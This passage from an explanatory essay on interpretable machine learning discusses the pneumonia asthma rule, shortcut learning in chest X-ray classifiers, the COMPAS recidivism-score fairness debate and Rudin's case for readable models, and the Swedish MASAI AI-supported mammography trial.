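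The asthma term again showed a lower risk. A doctor can correct this by setting the term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Setting it to zero treats asthmatics like the average patient, which still understates their risk if they are sent home. Redrawing it requires a number from medical knowledge, because the records do not contain one. Others of the 46 features, such as wheezing, may carry part of the asthma effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining changes the curves of the features correlated with it. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could therefore hide the fault instead of removing it.

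The curves also showed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd flat stretch between 40 and 120, where no patient had a recorded rate. Apparently staff had entered rates in that range as zero, meaning "normal".

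Models become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and nearly 200,000 training patients. It was about as accurate as the best black box, with an AUC of 0.7833 against 0.7835, but it had more than 4,000 terms. They examined its predictions for three patients, showing the six terms that contributed most to each patient's risk, and did not try to go through the full model. The terms they didn't examine could easily include a rule as bad as the asthma rule.

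### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

An additive model needs features that mean something to a doctor, and a single X-ray pixel means nothing to one. Most X-ray classifiers are therefore neural networks, and researchers have found their faults mainly by testing them at other hospitals.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect signs of pneumonia, then tested them on held-out images from the same source and on images from elsewhere.

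| Training images | AUC, same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The networks performed clearly worse elsewhere in three of the five comparisons. In the other two, where networks trained at a single source were tested in Indiana, the differences might have been due to chance. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so small drops would have been hard to detect.

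The network scored 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861. The network could evidently tell the hospitals apart, which helped it on the combined test but not in Indiana. At a threshold that caught 38 of the 39 Indiana cases, it also flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia, and its precision was 1.3%.

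(It still did better in Indiana than either of the networks trained at one source. Combining the data may have improved the network, even though it made the internal score misleading.)

To confirm the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 on the outside data from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer without outside data would have picked the second network, even though it did worse in Indiana.

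A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that it used the small metal markers that technicians place in the picture to indicate left or right. Blacking out the markers would not have removed the shortcut, because the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

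Training and testing at a single hospital does not solve the problem either. Another network classified 6,254 images from portable scanners at Mount Sinai as coming from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, without a single error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so a pneumonia model could also use the department as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues discovered what distinguished the two sets of images only later, when they looked through them by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

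### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020 many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that the training data were flawed. The healthy images often came from one collection and the COVID images from another, so any difference between the collections, however trivial, also separated the sick from the healthy.

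They trained networks in the same way. Their first dataset combined COVID images from scientific publications and websites with images of other patients from NIH. The second was meant to be cleaner, with both groups of images from the region of Valencia in Spain, although most of the hospitals that supplied COVID images had not supplied the others. DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on both datasets:

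| Training images | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Publications, websites and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost half or slightly more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which suggests that it did not arise merely because the published images showed unusually clear cases.

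They then used two explanation methods to find out what the networks had learned. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the published images, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. For the second method, they trained image generators to turn a healthy X-ray into one that looked like a COVID case, and the reverse. The generators changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The networks usually classified the altered images in the opposite category.

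Since saliency maps can mislead, DeGrave and colleagues tested these suspicions by editing images. When they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID image and a healthy one, the healthy patient's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about a one in a million chance to about one in two. The COVID patient's log odds fell from 10 to 4.37, but the predicted chance was still almost 99%. In another healthy image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in the COVID images, raised the log odds by more than 6, though the predicted chance stayed below 1%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

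As with the classifier of posts about atheism and Christianity, these networks' results on the outside test were reason enough to reject them, and the explanations mainly showed what to fix. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the network's design had little effect, whereas collecting better data had a large one. He and DeGrave recommend that each hospital in a study supply both COVID and non-COVID images.

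These networks probably harmed few patients, if any. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors relied on laboratory tests. At least one such model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it on patients or only for research.

### Faults that testing elsewhere misses

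The asthma rule would have passed external validation at any hospital that sends its asthmatics to intensive care, because few of them die, as the rule predicts. Only a hospital that treated asthmatics differently could have revealed the problem, and sending them home just to test a model would be unethical.

Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network trained on X-rays of treated patients may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes but miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who have not yet received one. Developers could catch this by scoring the network separately on patients without tubes, and examining which parts of the image the network uses is a good way to think of that test.

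DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both the old and the new hospitals, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, and that explanations should be a condition of clinical use. The estimate is uncertain because they did not measure how much the COVID networks relied on sex or beam direction. Whatever the exact share, a good result at a new hospital does not prove that a network is relying on the lungs.

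This is the strongest support so far for the strict requirement, because the fault could pass tests at many hospitals, yet a doctor could recognise it on sight. It also supports a weaker conclusion, that researchers can use a readable model to decide what to test in a black box. The 1990s researchers found the asthma rule in a readable model they had trained alongside the network. They could have tested the network for the same rule by changing "asthma" from no to yes in patients' records and checking whether the predicted risk fell. However, a readable model can't reveal patterns that only the black box is flexible enough to learn.

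### Faults that reading a model misses

Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. Suppose intensive care in the invented hospital had been less effective, and 12% of the asthmatics had died instead of 5%. The model would then show asthma as slightly riskier than average, as doctors expect, and nobody would correct it. Yet 20% of asthmatics would still die if they went home. The model can understate the danger of any feature that leads doctors to treat patients more intensively. Cancer, for example, clearly raises the risk in the additive model, but nobody can tell from the curve whether the increase is large enough.

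Doctors also cannot judge every detail that a readable model shows them. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but admit that it might be an artefact. To see whether the second jump persists, they propose training on another sample, which requires different data rather than a closer reading of the model.

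In images, people often cannot see the feature a model uses. Most patches of lung contained the difference between NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, but no doctor would have found it by looking at one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reviews evidence that networks use subtle cues not obvious to people. It lists sex, age and race as unintended predictors of disease in chest X-rays, breast scans, eye images and brain scans. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) warns that such shortcuts can make a model unfair as well as unreliable at other hospitals.

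*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) looks for shortcuts in a model that links chest X-rays with text. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal numbers, and it can detect information that no person would see in the image. A successful probe shows only that the network contains the information. Editing the image can help show whether the diagnosis depends on it.

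*RoentMod* (2025) makes such edits realistic by using an image generator to alter real chest X-rays. Its results suggest that networks trained to detect many conditions at once may use one condition as a stand-in for another. Both kinds of check could miss this, because if two conditions tend to occur together everywhere, the network will do well at other hospitals and a saliency map will highlight a medically sensible part of the chest. A more direct test is to add one condition to an image without the other and see which diagnoses change.

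### Checking the data

Developers can find some shortcuts in the training data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detector networks that test whether a difference, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the COVID images in a dataset from the others. If a detector does better than guessing, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a more general tool that gives developers statistics on a large dataset and suggests images to review by hand. The paper notes that adding data does not necessarily fix shortcut learning.

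Such checks could have stopped many of the COVID-19 networks at the start. They would not have flagged the asthma rule, because the pneumonia records were correct. The records did not show what happens to asthmatics who stay at home. A clinical trial would have shown this, and the 1990s project had been planning one. But some patients in the trial might have died before anyone noticed the rule.

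## COMPAS and the case for models people can read

The researchers who found the asthma rule could read their model because they had built it. Many defendants in American courts receive a risk score that they cannot check, because the company that sells the software keeps the formula secret. The best-known score comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.

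### What COMPAS computes

COMPAS belongs to Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* dates it to the 1990s and describes its input as the answers to 137 questions that defendants are asked after arrest. The questions include whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software returns a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1–4 "low", 5–7 "medium" and 8–10 "high".

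The company has published an outline of the calculation. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula for violent crime from its guide for users, which amounts to

$$\text{score} = -w_1 A - w_2 F + w_3 V + w_4 E + w_5 N.$$

Here $A$ is the defendant's age and $F$ is the age at first arrest. $V$, $E$ and $N$ are subscales for past violence, work and education, and past noncompliance, such as offending while on probation. The weights are secret. Rudin points out that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if the company revealed the model. Secrecy rather than complexity makes it a black box, so its owner could make it readable without any research.

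### Equal precision, unequal errors

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained the scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and kept 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. They treated a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest as reoffending, and "reoffend" has the same meaning below. The accuracy figures and reoffending rates in this table are calculated from the published counts.

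| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders flagged) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders not flagged) | 28% | 48% |

Black and white defendants whom COMPAS flagged as likely to reoffend did so at roughly the same rate. But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged, and ProPublica concluded that the score was biased.

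Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected this conclusion. It preferred "predictive parity", which means equal precision, a standard named in the title of its statement, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Northpointe's choice had precedent. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) notes that researchers in psychological testing already had accepted standards for deciding whether an instrument is free of predictive bias.

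Both sides' calculations were roughly correct, but no useful score could have passed both tests. In an invented example, a score either flags or doesn't flag each person in two groups of 900. In each group, 60% of flagged people and 30% of the others reoffend, so the score is equally well calibrated for both, meaning that a given result carries the same risk in either group. The groups differ only in their overall reoffending rates, which are 50% for group A and 40% for group B.

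| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 (360 reoffend) | 300 (180 reoffend) |
| Not flagged | 300 (90 reoffend) | 600 (180 reoffend) |
| False positive rate | 240 of 450 = 53% | 120 of 540 = 22% |
| False negative rate | 90 of 450 = 20% | 180 of 360 = 50% |

The gap resembles the one in Broward County, although the score treats nobody differently by group. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the precision, and $m$ the false negative rate. Out of $N$ people, the score correctly flags $pN(1-m)$. For each correct flag there are $(1-v)/v$ false ones, and $(1-p)N$ people do not reoffend, so

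$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m).$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and $m$ but a different $p$, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly. A court could equalise the error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but a flag would then indicate a higher risk in one group than in the other.

The reporters discovered the unequal error rates without seeing the formula, and a readable formula would not remove the conflict. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Readers also cannot tell from the formula whether the arrests reflect bias. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% in the table overstates how often Black defendants reoffend.

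The data have other weaknesses. ProPublica found that 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases paired a score with the wrong records, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a processing error in the two-year dataset. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues) criticises researchers who use the data as a routine benchmark without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice. The Broward figures also do not measure harm, because they compare pretrial scores with later arrests and leave out what judges decided. They therefore do not show that more white reoffenders received lighter sentences or parole because of their scores, as *Algorithmic fairness* infers.

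### Rudin's argument

For Rudin, the quarrel over fairness distracts from the secrecy. Her case against explaining black boxes runs roughly as follows.

1. An explanation that matched the black box on every input would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box any more. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.
2. An explanation can reproduce the outputs and still use different features.
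3. On records with meaningful features, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes.
4. For high-stakes decisions, people should therefore use interpretable models.

The mandate she proposes is milder than this suggests. It would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under either rule, a hospital could keep a black box that is more accurate than every interpretable model, which the strict requirement does not allow.

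### Explanations that are partly right

Rudin's first step is sound for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but many explanations have a much narrower scope. "With two fewer prior offences, this defendant would have scored 4" concerns one person and one change, and anyone able to run the software can confirm it. Such a statement can be perfectly faithful to the model within that scope. Rudin finds these counterfactual explanations insufficient, partly because they don't help a judge weigh facts that are missing from the database. That objection is often fair, but it concerns their usefulness rather than their accuracy.

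She also argues that an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so that nobody can trust the explanations or, therefore, the black box. For a single defendant this is largely right, because he can't tell whether his explanation is one of the bad ones. A developer hunting for a shortcut is better off. Suppose a method wrongly blames a hospital's marker in one X-ray out of ten, and the developer sees it blamed in 10 out of 20. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more false accusations is about seven in a million. (They may well not be independent. Saliency maps that trace edges will make the same mistake in every picture.)

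Rudin's last step, from a poor explanation to an untrustworthy black box, does not follow. A poor explanation undermines trust in a model if the explanation was the only reason for that trust, but a classifier with a good record in trials keeps that record however badly someone explains it. Besides, the 90% figure measures agreement on outputs, and by Rudin's own second step, even 100% agreement on a test set would not prove an explanation faithful.

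### When a summary blames race

Rudin's example of an explanation with the wrong features comes from ProPublica's analysis. Besides counting errors, ProPublica fitted a regression that predicted who would get a medium or high score from race, sex, age, prior offences, the type of charge and later reoffending. With the other factors held constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get such a score. Rudin objects that this regression is a second model, which can depend on race because race is correlated with age and criminal history, even if COMPAS uses only those two.

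Rudin and colleagues tried to work out how COMPAS really uses age. People with no criminal history, whose current arrest is their first, should have the lowest possible raw score for their age. If the published formula were right, plotting those lowest scores against age would give a straight line, but it gives a curve. For general reoffending, the score falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from then to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. After subtracting this curve, they found that the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

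Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's mistake as assuming that the score is linear in age. The regression ProPublica published sorts people into three age bands, but much the same objection applies. By their estimate, the violence score drops by 0.92 between ages 18 and 24, on a scale from about −4 to 1, but the "under 25" band treats those ages as identical. If the Black defendants in that band were younger on average than the white ones, the regression would attribute the resulting difference in scores to race.

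Northpointe later replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker take this as a sign that the age terms are indeed nonlinear, though only the company could confirm their reconstruction.

The episode is good evidence that a plausible summary can wrongly suggest that a model uses a feature it ignores, and that the mistake went uncorrected because the model was secret. It is weaker evidence against explanations in general, because anybody with access to the software could have changed one entry at a time and watched the score. The criticism also doesn't apply to ProPublica's error rates, which come from counting and not from the regression. A formula without race may still contain proxies for it. The questionnaire includes a question about how hard defendants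 find it to get a job above the minimum wage, which Rudin and colleagues consider a direct proxy for social and economic status.

### Typing errors and missing facts

Rudin adds a practical objection to complicated models. COMPAS, she writes, requires more than 130 entries, and staff sometimes mistype them. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

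$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73.$$

The arithmetic is right, but it is based on more entries than the risk scores use. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant states that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs, not the risk of reoffending. The documentation that Rudin and colleagues studied suggests that each risk score draws on up to 26 questionnaire items and two ages. The company probably counts a whole subscale as one input. With 28 entries, the chance of at least one error is about 25%, and with three it is 3%. Many errors would also not change a defendant's risk band.

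Simple models are also vulnerable to data-entry errors. Rudin and colleagues mention a transparent scoring system in which an error contributed to the release of a man who committed murder while on bail. In a model with three inputs, one wrong entry can reverse the output. The better argument for readability is that someone might notice the error. Some defendants have received COMPAS scores based on an incorrect criminal record and had no way to correct the decision. But a defendant needs to see the entry to contest it, and a court could show it to him without publishing the model's weights.

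The weights matter more to the judge. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which the judge is supposed to add, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could learn it from a list of inputs. But a judge who wants to allow for a new drug treatment programme also needs to know how much age or past offences contributed to the score, because otherwise there is no scale for the adjustment. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS partly because the score is only advisory. The law professor Brandon Garrett objected, in a comment that Rudin and colleagues quote, that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

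### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin sets COMPAS against a model short enough to memorise:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. In all other cases, predict no arrest.

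A program called CORELS learned this rule list from the Broward County data. It searches for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{n} + \lambda \times (\text{number of rules in } f),$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by correcting at least 1% of the predictions. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to discard most of them unseen, and it found the best list for these data in under a minute.

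| | COMPAS | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More than 130, by Rudin's count | Age, prior offences and, optionally, sex |
| Formula | Secret | The rules above |
| Cost | Software licence | Free |
| True and false positive rates in Broward County | Similar to the rule list's | Similar to COMPAS's |

Experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than with a standard machine-learning method, so a tie with it does not show that simple rules match the best complex models. Rudin supports that claim with other studies of reoffending, in which complex learned models did no better than simple ones.

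People without training can also predict recidivism about as accurately as COMPAS. For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A linear model with only two features did almost as well as COMPAS. equivant objected that the two-feature model had probably been tested on the data it was trained on, but said the other results confirmed that COMPAS works.

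In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. But the original design had told participants after every guess whether they were right. For violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit, people scored 83% with this feedback and 60% without it, against 89% for COMPAS. Predicting that nobody would reoffend violently would also have scored about 89%. On another dataset, with fuller descriptions and no feedback, the half of the defendants whom people ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who went back to prison, while the half ranked as riskiest by a logistic regression included 80%. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators still cite the 62% and 65% to argue that such tools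 are no more accurate than laypeople. The later experiments make that claim hard to defend. But they don't count against readable models, because logistic regression is itself a simple formula.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin reports that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. The evidence from individual datasets mostly supports her view.

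| Prediction | Black box | Readable model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest, Broward County | COMPAS: 65% accuracy | Logistic regression on five facts: 68% | Lin and colleagues |
| New arrest for violent crime, Broward County | COMPAS: 89% | Logistic regression: 89% | Lin and colleagues |
| Loan default, 2018 contest | Explained black boxes | Additive model: no difference in performance | Rudin |
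| Death from pneumonia | LogitBoost: AUC 0.849 | Additive model with pairs: 0.858 | Caruana and colleagues |

She expects this because, when data are noisy and limited, many different models predict almost equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Rearrest data seem to fit that description, since nothing in the table predicts any new arrest correctly much more than two-thirds of the time. Her argument makes a readable model likely in such cases but doesn't guarantee one.

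Large pretrained models for tables are a harder test of the case for models people can read. Such a model has already learned from other tables, so it can classify a new row without further training, using a set of labelled rows as context. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares the mean accuracies of these models and older methods on 386 tests from four benchmark collections.

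| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TabPFNv2 (pretrained) | 86.5% | 88.0% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| CatBoost (many decision trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Additive model | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

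When results are weighted by the number of datasets, the additive model's accuracy is only about one percentage point below CatBoost's but about 3.5 points below TabICLv2's. The larger gap means about 35 extra errors per 1,000 cases, which is too many to ignore if the cases are patients. The claim that readable models lose no accuracy on records looked stronger before pretrained models such as TabICLv2 arrived.

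The tests were limited to at most 1,600 rows of training data, and the additive model might catch up with more. They also used fixed datasets, whereas Rudin argues that the benefit of a readable model comes from improving the data. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed faults in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did. A benchmark that uses fixed datasets can't measure that kind of gain, though the gain can't be assumed for every project.

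Eisenberg and colleagues propose a compromise that scores 1.1 points below TabICLv2 on average. For each new case, a pretrained model selects similar past cases, and a simple linear formula, adjusted to those cases, makes the prediction. The user sees how much each feature added to the score, which is exactly the sum of these contributions. The contributions do not show how the features influenced the choice of similar cases, however, and Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a displayed weight of zero may still have affected the prediction. A loan applicant could truthfully be told that his postcode added nothing to the score, even though it had helped to select the people the model compared him with. The explanation is accurate about the formula but does not cover the whole system, so it narrowly fails the strict requirement to show what the classifier actually uses.

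### Images

Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains in image recognition, where a list of rules about pixels would make no sense. Her alternative is a network with an added layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images. To classify a bird, the network compares patches of the photo with a typical head, throat or wing of each species and adds up the weighted similarities. The prototypes are part of the calculation, so they don't have to be guessed afterwards. She reports that these networks have so far been about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

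This is more than a saliency map offers, but it leaves a gap like the one she criticises in saliency maps. They show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look nearly identical on the same photo. A prototype shows that one patch resembles another according to a similarity measure the network has learned, but not whether the resemblance lies in the shape of the beak, the colour or the sharpness of the picture. On a chest X-ray, a prototype of a metal marker would reveal the shortcut, but a prototype of ordinary-looking lung might not if the similarity came from the scanner.

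Rudin is too confident about X-rays when she writes that an interpretable or even an explained model would have made such confounding impossible to miss. Zech and colleagues used heat maps and still missed the difference between the two departments' scanners until they looked through the images by hand.

### Choices that the rules leave open

Anyone can see that the three-rule list flags a 20-year-old man with no criminal record but clears a 20-year-old woman with none. Whether a court may treat them differently is a legal and moral question, and leaving sex out of the model does not avoid it. ProPublica found that in Broward County, 61.2% of men with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with a high score. A judge who read the same score the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offers a separate test for women,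 but the county did not use it.

Age raises a similar difficulty, because the list's age limits are almost arbitrary. The version that Rudin and colleagues printed in 2020 has slightly different limits, 19 to 20 for men and 21 to 22 for people with two or three prior offences. The earlier list predicts that an 18-year-old man with no record will reoffend, but the later one doesn't. If many models are equally accurate, as Rudin believes, somebody has to choose among models that disagree about particular people. She and her colleagues say they don't recommend using this list, but they value it because critics can see what is wrong with it.

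A court cannot tell from reading the rules how CORELS weighed different kinds of error. CORELS minimises the number of wrong predictions, and accuracy, as Flores and colleagues pointed out, weighs wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release equally. A court that thought wrongful imprisonment twice as bad would need a different list.

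## Breast screening and trust based on trials

Three rules about age, sex and past offences predict arrests about as well as COMPAS, but mammograms (breast X-rays) don't come with a short list of facts from which to build such rules. The software that reads mammograms is typically a neural network. Researchers have tested it by giving it to radiologists and counting the cancers they find and miss. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the best evidence so far that such a classifier can deserve trust.

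### How the Swedish trial worked

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. These specialists are in short supply, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading, in two groups of about equal size. They excluded 19 of the women from the analysis.

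*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI as the first randomised trial to bring AI software into a mammography screening programme, and explains how the software was used. The software gave each examination a risk score. Examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At that rate, 100 examinations take 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, which is close to the measured reduction of 44.2%.

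The main question was whether this arrangement would miss more cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. The table combines the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with detection rates from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

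| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers had set the limit at a 20% increase in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The upper end is only just inside the limit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also notes that the 12% reduction may be due to chance. With AI, radiologists did little more than half the usual reading, found more cancers and probably did not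 miss many more.

The higher sensitivity is a little less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%.$$

AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found then, at a later stage, and others might never have harmed anyone. The European panel believes the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That inference is reasonable, but none of these results measures deaths.

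False alarms were not noticeably more common with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists called back 2.2% of those screened with AI and 2.0% of those screened without it. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

### What the radiologists still did

At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman on its own. When it marked a suspicious spot, the radiologist could examine the spot and disagree without knowing how the software had found it. The risk score was harder to check. After a low score, only one radiologist read the mammogram, and that radiologist had no way to tell whether the score was well founded. The evidence that dropping the second reader is safe comes from the interval cancers.

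MASAI therefore supports trust in radiologists working with this software, but it does not show that the software can work alone. ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial, came closer to testing that. Compared with the usual two radiologists, one radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers, and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Even in this trial, a conference of radiologists reviewed suspicious examinations. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of the three trials but advises readers not to use the average, because the trials addressed different questions.

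Results from routine use look similar. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while the share of women called back was nearly the same. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after screening began using AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These studies did not assign women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gains.

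### London's argument

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the general case for trust based on trials. People expect experts to explain their advice, and a structural engineer can do so because the science of loads and materials is nearly complete. But doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

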